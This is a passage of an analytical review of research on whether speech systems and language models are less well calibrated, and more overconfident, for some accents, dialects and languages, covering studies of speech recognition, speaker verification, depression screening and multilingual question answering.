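Speech recognisers can do just as badly on native speakers of a regional dialect. *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* (Serditova and Tang, 2026) used recorded conversations from the Newcastle area in north-east England. In a pilot, Google's and Deepgram's recognisers made so many errors that the researchers dropped them. The best of the four they tried, Rev AI set to British English, had an average word error rate of 32%. All the speakers came from the same area, so this figure doesn't separate the effect of the dialect from that of casual speech.

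Differences by gender and age are less consistent. Serditova and Tang describe a 2025 study by Jahan and colleagues that tested twenty recognisers on four collections of English speech. Few recognisers did reliably worse for one gender or age group, and those that did mostly made more errors for men. Errors differed more by birthplace and native language, and between African American and mainstream American English.

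### What error rates leave open

None of these figures shows whether a recogniser is more overconfident for the groups it serves badly. Take the averages from Koenecke and colleagues and suppose, to keep things simple, that every error is a substitution. The recogniser then gets 81% of white speakers' words right and 65% of Black speakers' words. Suppose also that its average confidence for white speakers is 0.81, which matches its accuracy. Its average confidence for Black speakers could be any of these:

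| Average confidence for Black speakers | Share right | Difference | What a user would experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 65% | +16 points | More errors, with no extra warning |
| 0.65 | 65% | 0 points | More errors, with a fair warning |
| 0.55 | 65% | −10 points | More errors, and too many warnings |

The first row is dangerous for anybody who checks only the low-confidence words, because they can miss errors. In the last row, they waste time checking correct words.

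A recogniser's confidence very probably falls to some extent on unfamiliar accents, because it often spreads its probability over several candidate words, which lowers the score of the one it outputs. The recogniser is more overconfident on those accents only if its confidence falls less than its accuracy.

### Amazon's worst-served ZIP codes

*Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, by Dheram and colleagues at Amazon, reports the largest published comparison of recogniser confidence between groups of speakers. They had 4.5 million hours of speech to a voice assistant, from 41,696 US ZIP codes. They didn't know who the speakers were, so they used census data to find ZIP codes where one demographic category made up at least 75% of the population. They tried several categories and kept the one with the largest gap in confidence, which gave them 431 ZIP codes.

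Average confidence in those ZIP codes was 11.7% below the overall average. In a smaller, transcribed set of recordings, the word error rate was 41.7% higher in the 431 ZIP codes. That set had 2 hours of speech from the 431 ZIP codes and 31 hours from everywhere else. People also found the speech harder to transcribe. Three people transcribed each utterance independently, and all three disagreed on 26.2% of utterances from the 431 ZIP codes, compared with 16.9% elsewhere. Some of the recogniser's extra errors may therefore be mistakes in the reference transcripts, although a fourth person settled the cases where all three disagreed.

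Confidence did fall where accuracy was worse, but we can't tell whether it fell far enough, because Amazon published only relative differences, which are consistent with both good calibration and serious overconfidence. The confidence score here estimates the probability that the whole output is correct. Suppose every utterance has five words and errors are independent. If the word error rate is 6% in most places and 41.7% higher, or 8.5%, in the worst-served ones, the share of utterances with no errors drops from 73% to 64%, a relative fall of about 13%. The 11.7% fall in confidence would nearly match that. But if the two word error rates are 10% and 14.2%, the share of utterances with no errors drops from 59% to 47%, a relative fall of 21%, and confidence has fallen only about half as far as it should.

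Before measuring word error rates, Dheram and colleagues removed the 3.9% of utterances with the lowest confidence, most of which were noise. If a disproportionate share of the real speech they removed came from the 431 ZIP codes, the true gap in errors is larger than 41.7%. The confidence and error figures come from different sets of recordings, which further complicates the comparison.

A more basic problem is that Dheram and colleagues chose the group because its confidence was low. This was reasonable, since measuring confidence needs no human transcripts and so can be done on millions of hours of speech. But it means the study could only have found a group whose confidence had fallen. The next table shows three invented neighbourhoods.

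| Neighbourhood | Average confidence | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 92% | 0 points |
| B | 0.80 | 80% | 0 points |
| C | 0.92 | 76% | +16 points |

Searching for low confidence scores identifies B, where the scores match the recogniser's accuracy, but misses C, where the recogniser is less accurate and its scores don't reflect this. A company that adds training data where confidence is low will therefore improve recognition for B but not for C.

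Amazon's second way of finding badly served speakers would also miss groups that the recogniser misheard with high confidence. The researchers sorted speakers into 50 clusters of similar voices, ranked the clusters by average confidence and took the lowest tenth. These clusters had a word error rate 65% higher than the rest, so the method did find badly served speakers, and it found more of them than the ZIP codes did. To find the groups it misses, somebody has to transcribe a random sample from every cluster, including those with high average confidence.

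### Other studies of recogniser confidence

To answer this directly for transcription, a study would have to report a recogniser's ECE or signed difference separately for each accent or dialect. Such a study is hard to find and may not exist. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) reviews 44 papers on speech technology and linguistic diversity and identifies four areas of research, none of which is confidence or calibration.

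Researchers have broken down recogniser confidence by factors other than accent. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) reports ECE by level of background noise, and *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) shows that confidence varies with the speaker's emotion and the length of the utterance. Anyone who compares accents will have to keep noise, emotion and utterance length the same across groups.

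Jia and Van hamme trained a recogniser on audiobooks and tested it on other audiobooks and on Common Voice, a collection of sentences recorded by volunteers with many accents. They used only the US recordings from Common Voice, so they did not compare calibration across accents. On these recordings, 48.3% of tokens were wrong, missing or added, compared with 5.6% on audiobooks. ECE for tokens was 15.99%, compared with 1.75% on audiobooks.

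The gap between average confidence and the share of correct tokens can't exceed the expected calibration error (ECE), so these figures limit how much confidence could have changed. If few of the errors were missing tokens, average confidence must have dropped by more than 20 points on the unfamiliar recordings, yet the ECE still grew about ninefold. All the speakers had American accents, so this result concerns differences in recordings and texts. If an unfamiliar accent affects a recogniser in a similar way, confidence should also fall, but by an amount that doesn't match the fall in accuracy.

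*On the calibration of powerset speaker diarization models* (2024) reports a similar result for diarization, the task of working out who is speaking at each moment. The models tended to be worst calibrated on the types of recording where they made the most errors, mostly because they were overconfident. This study also compares types of recording, not groups of people.

*Confidence-based Ensembles of End-to-End Speech Recognition Models* (2023) provides some evidence that confidence responds to dialect itself. It describes a system that runs several recognisers, each suited to a different kind of speech, and keeps the output of the most confident one. The tests included African American speech from CORAAL and a collection of accents from the British Isles. Choosing by confidence worked better than using a separate program to identify the kind of speech. This method could succeed only if a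 recogniser tends to be less confident on a dialect it wasn't trained for.

However, the system only compares the recognisers' confidence scores, so the scores don't need to be calibrated. If one recogniser gives an utterance 0.95 and another gives it 0.90, the system picks the first, and it would do the same if the scores were correctly 0.70 and 0.50. The researchers also searched 2,960 ways of computing confidence, and the recogniser's ordinary token probabilities did worse than their preferred measure. A commercial service that reports ordinary probabilities may well be less sensitive to dialect than this system.

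Aggarwal and colleagues compared languages rather than dialects, and measured how well confidence scores rank correct words above incorrect ones. They trained a small confidence model on English recordings and used it to score the words in Whisper's transcripts. On clean English audiobooks, its AUROC was 0.80, slightly better than the 0.78 of Whisper's own token probabilities. It did worse than the token probabilities on Portuguese audiobooks, at 0.73 against 0.79, and slightly worse on Italian and French. Language doesn't fully explain these results, because the small model also did worse on two of the six English collections.

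A much larger confidence model, built from Whisper itself and also trained only on English, beat the token probabilities in every language tested. A model trained on one group's speech can therefore give useful confidence scores for other groups, but the small model shows that it may not. A developer who tested the small model only on English audiobooks would have seen an improvement and missed the problem. The tests don't show which language had the most overconfident scores, because Aggarwal and colleagues recalibrated all the scores before computing normalised cross-entropy, their only measure that depends on the scores' actual values.

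### Accents in speaker verification

The clearest direct evidence that a speech system can be overconfident about some accents comes from speaker verification. Estevez and Ferrer tested it on YouTube recordings of 159 male public figures speaking English with the accents of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and India. They cut each recording into four pieces of about 16 seconds and compared each piece with every piece of the other recordings from the same country. The two men in each different-speaker trial therefore shared an accent, as a suspect and the real culprit often would.

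Estevez and Ferrer tested twelve systems, each with two main parts. A neural network turns each recording into an *embedding*, a list of a few hundred numbers that describes the voice. A second program, the *backend*, compares two embeddings and produces a likelihood ratio. They combined two networks with three backends and trained each backend twice, once on the original data and once with the nationalities balanced.

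Without balancing, results for French, Italian, Spanish and Indian accents were much worse than for US and UK accents on Cllr, which measures both calibration and ranking. Minimum Cllr, which leaves calibration out, varied much less between countries. Its wide confidence intervals overlapped for every country, so any real difference in ranking ability was too small to detect with 17 to 19 men in each group. Most of the gap came from poor calibration. The systems could still tell two Indian-accented men apart reasonably well, but they gave likelihood ratios that were far too high when the two recordings came from different men.

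The rarity of an accent in the training data explains only part of this. German and Canadian speakers were rare too, yet the systems did about as well for them as for US and UK speakers. Estevez and Ferrer suggest this is because those accents share many sounds with the common ones. Results for Australians depended on which of the two networks was used. With the older one they were about as good as for Canadians, but with the newer one they were as poor as for the badly served countries, even though the newer network had an error rate of 0.69% on a standard test, against 3.2% for the older one. Switching to the more accurate network would therefore have made the likelihood ratios for Australians less trustworthy.

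Estevez and Ferrer used one threshold for all speakers, a likelihood ratio of about 19. They weighted a false alarm 19 times as heavily as a missed match, and for a calibrated system this threshold minimizes the expected weighted error. With the older network and the simplest backend, trained without balancing, the false alarm rate (the share of different-speaker trials that the system accepts as a match) was 8.63% for Indian-accented men and roughly a tenth of that for US men.

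A difference in false alarms doesn't by itself prove miscalibration, since a system that finds one group harder to tell apart can make more false alarms for it and still be calibrated. But there is a limit. If likelihood ratios are calibrated, then ratios of 19 or more must occur at least 19 times as often in same-speaker trials as in different-speaker trials:

share of same-speaker trials accepted ≥ 19 × share of different-speaker trials accepted

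For Indian-accented men, the system missed 5.58% of true matches and so accepted 94.42%. Dividing this by the false-match rate of 8.63% gives a likelihood ratio of about 11 for the accepted matches as a whole. The system had assigned each of them a ratio of 19 or higher, so it was overconfident about Indian-accented men, regardless of its results for other groups.

Suppose the police have a recording of a crime and 20 suspects with the same accent, one of whom is the speaker. On average, the system will match the recording to 1.6 of the 19 innocent men if the suspects have Indian accents, and to about 0.16 if they have US accents. If the system misses true matches equally often for both accents, then over many such cases 85% of its matches would be correct for US speakers, but only 37% for Indian speakers. A calibrated system with this threshold would be correct at least half the time for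 both.

### What balancing the training data repaired

In the balanced versions, Estevez and Ferrer gave the same influence on the backend to each nationality with at least 100 speakers in the training data, and grouped all the rarer ones together. They didn't collect new recordings or retrain the networks. The balancing removed nearly all the calibration loss for most accents without worsening results for the majority accents. In the best balanced system that used the older network, the false alarm rate was 0.51% for Indian-accented men and 0.26% for US men.

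The rate for Indian speakers fell to about a seventeenth of its earlier level, though part of the drop may be due to a more advanced backend, which adjusts its likelihood ratios to the recording conditions and the amount of speech. However, the system now missed 10.8% of true matches for Indian-accented men, up from 5.58%. This trade-off is good for a suspect in a criminal case, but it means that an Indian-accented man trying to get into his bank account is wrongly turned away about twice as often as before, and more often than US customers, for whom the figure was 7.64%.

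The remaining gap between 0.51% and 0.26% may be unrelated to accent. Each group had so few men that the Indian group may, by chance, have included some who sounded alike, which is the explanation Estevez and Ferrer favour.

They also report a summary called the *fairness discrepancy rate*, which is 1 when error rates are the same for all groups:

FDR = 1 − (0.95 × largest gap in false alarm rates + 0.05 × largest gap in miss rates)

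The best balanced systems scored 0.989 and 0.990. These scores are less impressive than they look, because false alarm rates are so small that even the original tenfold difference between Indian and US speakers would by itself have taken only about 0.07 off a perfect score.

Estevez and Ferrer tested whether balancing helps with accents that are missing from the training data. They removed the Indian speakers and retrained the balanced system on the other eight nationalities. Its results for Indian speakers were then no better than without any balancing. They suspect that a system trained on many more accents would do better on a new one, but they didn't have the data to test this. Until somebody does, a company that has balanced its training data can't assume that this helps customers whose accents were missing from it.

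The study has several limits besides its all-male sample. The two networks were trained on speech from more than 7,000 people, including the test speakers, though the backends' training data excluded them. Estevez and Ferrer expected this overlap to make the results somewhat optimistic without changing the pattern across accents. That is plausible, since the 159 test speakers are a small part of the data and every accent group had the same advantage, but they had yet to retrain the networks without those speakers. The systems also date from 2022, and newer ones may have been trained on a wider range of accents. The results show that accent can ruin calibration while leaving ranking ability largely unchanged, but they should not be used as estimates for any current product.

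### Screening for depression and anxiety

Some companies also use speech to look for signs of illness. In *A multimodal Bayesian Network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction*, Norbury, Fairs and colleagues (2025) describe a system that estimates the probability that someone has depression or anxiety from two recordings, one of the person reading aloud and one of them talking about their recent mood. Most of the researchers work for thymia, the London company that developed the system.

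The researchers had recordings from 30,135 people. They set aside 6,325 people to correct the system's probabilities and another 2,431 for the final test, of whom about 1,500 had the information needed to test each condition. ECE was 0.018 for depression and 0.015 for anxiety, and AUROC was 0.84 and 0.83. The table shows the difference in ECE between the two groups in each comparison, with group sizes from the depression test.

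| Groups compared | People in each | Gap in ECE, depression | Gap in ECE, anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| White / all other ethnicities | 1,086 / 404 | 0.055 | 0.061 |
| Women and non-binary people / men | 975 / 514 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Female / male at birth | 974 / 515 | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| Without / with a chronic illness | 894 / 595 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| UK accent / US or any other accent | 617 / 862 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
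| Under 35 / 35 and over | 720 / 769 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Laptop / phone or tablet | 876 / 607 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

For both depression and anxiety, the largest gap in ECE is by ethnicity. Since ECE can't be negative, the gap of 0.055 for depression means that at least one group had an ECE of 0.055 or more. That is three times the overall figure and above 0.05, which Norbury and colleagues cite as a rule-of-thumb limit for a clinically useful system. For anxiety, at least one group had an ECE of 0.061 or more, four times the overall figure. AUROC, which measures ranking ability, differed less. It was 0.85 for white participants and 0.84 for the others on depression, and 0.84 and 0.81 on anxiety.

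Norbury and colleagues nevertheless call the differences by ethnicity minimal. They seem to have relied on the Brier score, which differed between groups by only 0.009 for depression and 0.005 for anxiety. But this kind of problem barely changes the Brier score. If a system's probabilities were 0.06 too high for everyone in a group, the group's Brier score would rise by 0.0036.

The Brier score is also higher for a group in which a condition is more common, as long as it affects fewer than half of that group, because the outcome is harder to predict. This may partly explain why Norbury and colleagues single out sex, gender and chronic illness as the comparisons with some evidence of a calibration difference. Anxiety was much more common among women than men in their training data. Judged by ECE, the ethnicity comparison most needs re-examining.

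Chance could explain some of the ethnicity gap. The smaller group had only 404 people, and sampling noise inflates ECE more in small samples. With ten equally full bins, this would produce an average gap of about 0.02, well short of 0.055. But Norbury and colleagues give no confidence interval for the gap, and it is the largest of seven gaps for each condition. The two conditions also don't confirm each other independently, because almost the same people took both tests. The evidence suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one.

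Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether a system's probabilities are too high or too low. If they were too high for people from ethnic minorities, the system would send too many of them for further assessment, and if they were too low, it would reassure people who needed help. The signed difference between the average predicted probability and the observed rate in each group would show the direction of the error, and calculating it takes no more data than ECE does.

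The gap by accent was small, but the comparison was unlikely to detect a problem like the one in speaker verification because Norbury and colleagues put everyone without a UK accent into one group. An American and a person from Lagos or Delhi therefore count as having the same accent. If Americans made up most of the group, good calibration for them would hide poor calibration for the rest. Ethnicity and accent may also overlap, so some of the gap by ethnicity could be due to how people speak. Comparing accents within each ethnic group would help separate the two, but with only 404 people outside the white group, the subgroups would soon become very small.

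It is also hard to know who really has the condition, because the participants reported their own symptoms and diagnoses and no clinician checked them. If people in one group are more reluctant to report low mood on a questionnaire, the system will look overconfident about that group even when its probabilities are right. Estevez and colleagues also found that the miscalibration of their voice disorder detector differed between groups defined by gender and age. Norbury and colleagues recommend testing their system against clinicians' diagnoses, and on a wider range of accents and people speaking a second language, before anyone uses it in a clinic.

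## Are language models more overconfident in some dialects and languages?

When a language model does worse on text typed by some group of speakers, the likely causes are their grammar and vocabulary, or their use of another language. Researchers have mostly measured accuracy across dialects, while several studies of languages have also recorded confidence. We therefore know more about calibration across languages than across the dialects of one language.

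### Questions rewritten in a dialect

Researchers isolate the effect of a dialect by asking a model the same questions in standard English and in the dialect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used three sets of questions: BoolQ (yes/no questions that people had typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects). The program Multi-VALUE rewrote the questions by applying grammatical rules. Its rules for African American English, for example, turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". The table gives the percentage of right answers for two of the three models and five of the seven varieties of English.

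| Variety of English | Mistral 7B, BoolQ | GPT-4o mini, BoolQ | GPT-4o mini, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 85.4 | 87.7 | 71.5 |
| Southern | 83.3 | 85.8 | 69.8 |
| African American | 82.6 | 85.8 | 69.2 |
| Indian | 81.2 | 85.4 | 68.8 |
| Singaporean | 79.8 | 84.6 | 68.7 |

These losses are much smaller than the "up to a 20% reduction in accuracy" in the paper's abstract. That figure counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, so it includes answers that went from right to wrong but not those that went from wrong to right. The third model, Gemma 2B, lost 21.6% of its right answers on MMLU when the questions were in Singaporean English, but its overall accuracy was 34.1% in both versions, so it must have gained about as many right answers as it lost. That accuracy isn't far above guessing, and guesses easily change with the wording.

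The largest loss in overall accuracy that Pan and colleagues report, 6.1 points for GPT-4o mini on MMLU in Chicano English, is too high. Multi-VALUE changed only 6,772 questions for Chicano English, while the standard English accuracy comes from 11,672. GPT-4o mini answered 65.4% of the changed questions correctly and kept 95.2% of the right answers it had given to the standard English versions. It therefore got at most 68.7% of those 6,772 questions right in standard English (65.4 / 0.952), so the true loss was at most 3.3 points. The largest loss measured on nearly identical sets of questions is 5.6 points, for Mistral 7B on BoolQ in Singaporean English.

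Freer rewriting can lower accuracy much more. In *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rewrote problems from 12 tests in five dialects, guided by three examples of each dialect, and the researchers discarded versions too close to the original. DeepSeek-V3 solved 89.5% of one set of school maths problems in standard English but only 60.9% in African American English. When prompted to reason step by step, it solved 90.3% and 84.1% respectively. The model could evidently interpret most of the rewritten problems, but needed step-by-step reasoning to solve some of them.

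Other results in EnDive favour the dialects. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 solved 86.5% of one set of programming problems in African American English and 74.3% in standard English. There is no obvious reason why a dialect would make Python problems easier to solve, so at least some of these differences probably come from how the researchers rewrote and selected the problems.

Rewrites by native speakers are more convincing than Multi-VALUE's. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), speakers of African American English rewrote more than 1,200 reasoning problems without changing their meaning or correct answers. Pan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that human-written dialect lowers accuracy more than Multi-VALUE's version does. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) reports a similar problem in Arabic,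 where almost all the models tested got more questions right in a prestigious dialect than in a less prestigious one.

### What a loss of accuracy implies about confidence

Pan and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues didn't record how confident the models were, so their results don't show whether the models were more overconfident in dialect. They do suggest how large the problem could be. When a model answers the same questions in standard English and in a dialect,

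rise in overconfidence = loss of accuracy − fall in average confidence

If a model is no more confident in the dialect, its overconfidence can rise by at most the accuracy it loses. That limit is 5.6 points for Mistral 7B on BoolQ in Singaporean English. For DeepSeek-V3 on the maths problems in African American English, it is about 29 points without step-by-step reasoning and 6 points with it.

How close a model comes to this limit depends on how far its confidence falls. Xia and colleagues varied the wording of prompts and found that most ways of estimating confidence gave similar scores as long as the answer kept the same meaning. They didn't test dialects, but if confidence stays as steady when a question changes from standard English to a dialect, most of the lost accuracy will turn into overconfidence.

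Pan and colleagues calculated a measure that resembles confidence, *perplexity*, which is how unlikely a text is according to a language model. It rose substantially when the questions were in dialect, most of all in Singaporean English. But it describes the wording of the questions, not confidence in the answers. A model may assign a low probability to "She always be studying" and still assign a high probability to a wrong answer to a question containing that sentence. The perplexity figures also came from a separate model, not from the three that answered the questions.

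A literature search found no study that measures calibration on questions asked in African American, Singaporean or Indian English, or in Arabic dialects. Such a study would take little more work than the accuracy tests, because a researcher could repeat those tests with an open model and save the probability of each chosen answer.

### Regional expressions in Chinese

The nearest thing to a calibration study of dialect users' own language is *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models on 2,607 questions about Chinese expressions from five regions. Writers familiar with each region wrote its questions. Each question presents a conversation containing a local expression, and the model must choose all the correct interpretations and no wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

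| Region | Average of the 11 models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9 | 81.9 | 83.4 |
| Mainland China | 58.1 | 81.0 | 85.6 |
| Malaysia | 54.2 | 73.6 | 78.1 |
| Hong Kong | 39.4 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| Singapore | 31.5 | 57.7 | 79.5 |

The models averaged 29 points lower on the Singapore questions than on the Taiwan ones. The questions differ by region, but Singapore's were probably not much harder, since people did almost as well on them. The models' scores varied most on the Hong Kong questions, many of which are in Cantonese. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 80.8% of these right, close to the human score, while SEA-LION, a model designed for South-East Asian languages, got 8.5%.

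Zheng and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that three open models assigned to the possible answers, and found that the models often put high confidence on wrong interpretations. Anyone relying on that confidence would therefore get little warning when a model misread a local expression.

This doesn't establish that the models are more overconfident about one region than another. Establishing that would require comparing the models' average confidence with their accuracy for each region.

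The method may also have made the models look more confident than they would be in ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues calculated probabilities only over the listed answers, so a model's uncertainty about an unfamiliar expression could show up only as probability spread evenly across those answers. The test also measures knowledge of regional vocabulary, so someone from Singapore who asks a model about tax law without using local expressions might get an answer as good as anyone else's.

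### An Indian English task with unusually good calibration

One test that did measure confidence on dialect text found the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. It used a *decision model*, which doesn't write text but takes a question and a list of possible answers, picks one, and gives a probability for each. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested the first commercial decision model, TypeSafe's Jev, on 18 tasks in which social scientists label text, for example by its emotion or political ideology. They compared it with 19 language models and two small open decision models.

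One of the tasks used sentences in Indian English. Ibrahim and Zaki preregistered a prediction that Jev would be less well calibrated on it than on comparable tasks, because dialect text was probably rare in Jev's training data. Jev's ECE on the Indian English task was 0.063, compared with a median of 0.157 on the seven other tasks that involved labelling single sentences or short texts. When its confidence was at least 0.90, it was right 92.2% of the time.

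The task had only 266 items. On a sample that small, with 15 equally full bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.06 to 0.09 by chance. Jev's result is therefore about as good as one could expect from a test this size. A larger test might still reveal some miscalibration, but not much.

The other 21 models all had an ECE of at least 0.181 on the Indian English task. The three best calibrated overall, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, had a median ECE of between 0.066 and 0.075 across 15 tasks, so their calibration error on Indian English was more than twice their median. This is roughly what Ibrahim and Zaki had expected of Jev. Their experiment is a counterexample to the idea that every model is less well calibrated on dialect text, but it isn't evidence that models in general are at least as well calibrated on it as on other text.

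Part of Jev's advantage comes from accuracy. Jev was right and the best language model was wrong on 106 of the 266 items, while the reverse happened on 40, so Jev was about 25 points more accurate on this task. With the same average confidence as Jev, that model would have been about 25 points more overconfident. The confidence measures also differed, since Jev's came from its own probabilities and the language models had to state a number from 0 to 100.

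The largest limitation is that the models only had to identify which grammatical feature of Indian English a sentence contained, and didn't answer questions from people who speak it. A model could be well calibrated when it identifies a feature and still be overconfident when it answers a question that uses the same feature. Ibrahim and Zaki accept that a single task can't support a claim about fairness, and call for tests on more dialects and languages.

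### Biased ratings are a different problem

Many studies of dialect measure how a model rates people, not how often it is right. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and aggression. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version that crowd workers wrote to express the same thing.

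The models tended to rate the African American English tweets as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. The difference was larger when a model saw both tweets side by side, as it might when ranking job applicants, and even larger when the prompt named the dialects. Other versions of Llama, one of the models, showed the side-by-side effect less consistently.

None of this is evidence of miscalibration, because there is no correct rating to compare the model's with. A model that rates a tweet 2 out of 5 for intelligence isn't estimating the probability that an answer is right. Kondapally and colleagues also looked at the probability a model assigned to each possible rating. These probabilities can look like confidence, but they only measure how likely the model is to give each rating, which has no connection with whether the rating is deserved.

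A model's ratings can be biased even when its confidence is well calibrated. For example, a model might predict how a prejudiced manager will rate applicants and be right exactly as often as its confidence implies. Conversely, a model might give the same rating to two tweets in different dialects but be overconfident when it answers factual questions in one of those dialects.

The two problems also need different remedies. Kondapally and colleagues retrained Llama to give both tweets in a pair the rating it had originally given the standard English one. This narrowed the difference on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but less reliably when it compared them. The same approach could make calibration worse. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in standard English with a confidence of 0.90, and 80% correctly in a dialect with a confidence of 0.80. It is calibrated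 in both, even though its confidence differs. Training it to use 0.90 for both would make it overconfident by 10 percentage points in the dialect.

### Confidence in sixteen African languages

Researchers have measured confidence directly across languages, and most have found it less reliable outside English. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in English were wrong, compared with 18% in Mandarin. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration from a model's intermediate layers, reports accuracy, ECE and AUROC for each language.

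A model's confidence can track its accuracy closely even when the model is poorly calibrated. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) describes an earlier test by Koto and colleagues on 40 sets of Arabic exam questions, in which three models' average confidence was almost perfectly correlated with their accuracy. This suggests that confidence can indicate which subjects to trust a model on most, but a model that was 20 points overconfident in every subject would also show a perfect correlation.

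Grimbly's study of 16 African languages gives the most detailed comparison with English. Its main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option questions, which professional translators put into languages such as Swahili and Wolof. Grimbly measured a model's confidence as the probability of its chosen option. Every question appeared four times with its options in different positions, so that any tendency to favour a position would average out. The table gives the results for the seven main models, with English first in each pair and the African-language average second.

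| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 55% / 31% | 0.41 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% / 33% | 0.24 / 0.47 | 0.77 / 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% / 34% | 0.27 / 0.50 | 0.82 / 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% / 33% | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.79 / 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% / 38% | 0.25 / 0.41 | 0.84 / 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82% / 39% | 0.15 / 0.48 | 0.90 / 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% / 40% | 0.14 / 0.30 | 0.88 / 0.63 |

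On average, ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages. AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.82 in English, so confidence was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gap in AUROC was similar on AfriXNLI, a test of logical inference, at 0.58 compared with 0.78.

Five of the seven models must have been overconfident about many of their answers in African languages, because their ECE in those languages is larger than their accuracy. Confidence can't fall below zero, so underconfidence alone can't produce an ECE larger than the accuracy.

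Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61% in English to 33% in the African languages, about as sharply as several other models', but its ECE rose only from 0.22 to 0.24, so its confidence must have fallen a long way too. Qwen2.5-32B was one of the most accurate models in both English and the African languages, yet its ECE more than tripled. A developer who chose it over Llama for its accuracy would get much less trustworthy confidence estimates in African languages.

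The confidence a model states may be even less reliable than its token probabilities. When Grimbly asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, ECE in the African languages was 0.56, compared with 0.43 for token probabilities on the same questions. In English the two methods did about equally well. Some of the difference may arise because asking for confidence changes the answer. The two prompts led to the same choice on only 73% of the African-language questions. But the extra error remained on questions where the choice was the same. The extra error was small on AfriXNLI, so this result may depend on the kind of question.

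### Is the confidence worse, or are the questions harder?

A question translated from English into Wolof will be harder for a model that reads Wolof badly, and a model's confidence may be less informative on hard questions in any language. Grimbly tested this by changing which English questions were compared with the African-language ones.

In one comparison, Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy fell to the level of the African languages. The gap in AUROC almost disappeared, and the difference in ECE reversed. ECE was 0.09 better for the African languages, because the models gave confident wrong answers to many of the hardest English questions. On the hardest tenth of those questions, AUROC was only 0.54, lower than the 0.60 for all the African-language questions.

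Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained when Grimbly sorted the questions into ten groups by their difficulty in English and compared AUROC within each group. The share depended on which models supplied the difficulty ratings and how much weight each group received.

But the models were still much less accurate in the African languages than in English, by 46 to 56 points in the four easiest groups. As described earlier, this could mean that the models' confidence is less reliable in African languages or that the questions are harder for them in those languages.

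Grimbly would need questions that a model answers equally accurately in both languages, and well above chance, to tell the two apart, but the data contain hardly any. Accuracy was similar in the two languages only on the hardest questions, where the models were nearly guessing and their confidence did little to indicate which answers were correct in either language.

The evidence slightly favours difficulty as the explanation. Across models and groups of questions, the gap in AUROC closely followed the gap in accuracy (a correlation of 0.86) and was near zero where the accuracies were equal. But we would also expect this if poor comprehension harmed both accuracy and confidence. In any case, a question's difficulty in English is a weak guide to its difficulty in the African languages, because the correlation between how often models got a question right in English and in the African languages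 was only 0.35.

When Grimbly machine-translated the African-language questions back into English, accuracy rose by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06, which closed about a quarter of the gap at equal English difficulty. The gap was also about half as large for elementary maths, where most of the answer options are numbers. Both results suggest that part of the gap comes from difficulty reading the language. Machine translation can introduce mistakes that make a question harder or change its answer, so the gap that remains after translation doesn't show a separate problem with the confidence.

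### How many questions a model could safely answer

For someone deciding whether to use a model, the cause matters less than how many questions it can answer at an acceptable error rate. Grimbly supposed that a model answers only the questions it is most confident about and passes the rest to a person. If its error rate on the questions it answers can't exceed its error rate on all the English questions, the models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%). The share was highest for Swahili, at about 20%.

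Low accuracy explains about half of the shortfall. Even if the models had been more confident in every right answer than in every wrong one, they could have answered only 50.8% of the questions without exceeding the limit, leaving the rest to a person. Their poor ranking of answers by confidence explains the drop from 50.8% to 7.6%.

Better calibration didn't change the share of questions that the models could answer. Grimbly corrected the confidence scores for each model and language, which lowered ECE in African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05 on new questions, but the correction left the answers in the same order of confidence. The 7.6% is also somewhat high, because Grimbly chose the cut-off after seeing which answers were right, while a company would have to choose it in advance.

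Larger models may not close the gap by themselves. As the Qwen2.5 models grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, English accuracy rose from 55% to 82%, while accuracy in the African languages rose only from 30% to 39%. The gap in AUROC widened because confidence became much more informative in English and only a little more informative in the African languages.

Grimbly's study tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and seven of the ten in the full set came from the Qwen family. Today's leading models are far stronger than any of these, so the results are weak evidence of how they would score. All the questions were multiple-choice and translated from English. Questions written by speakers of Swahili or Wolof could be easier for a model because the wording would be natural, or harder because they might concern local matters that rarely appear in its training data.

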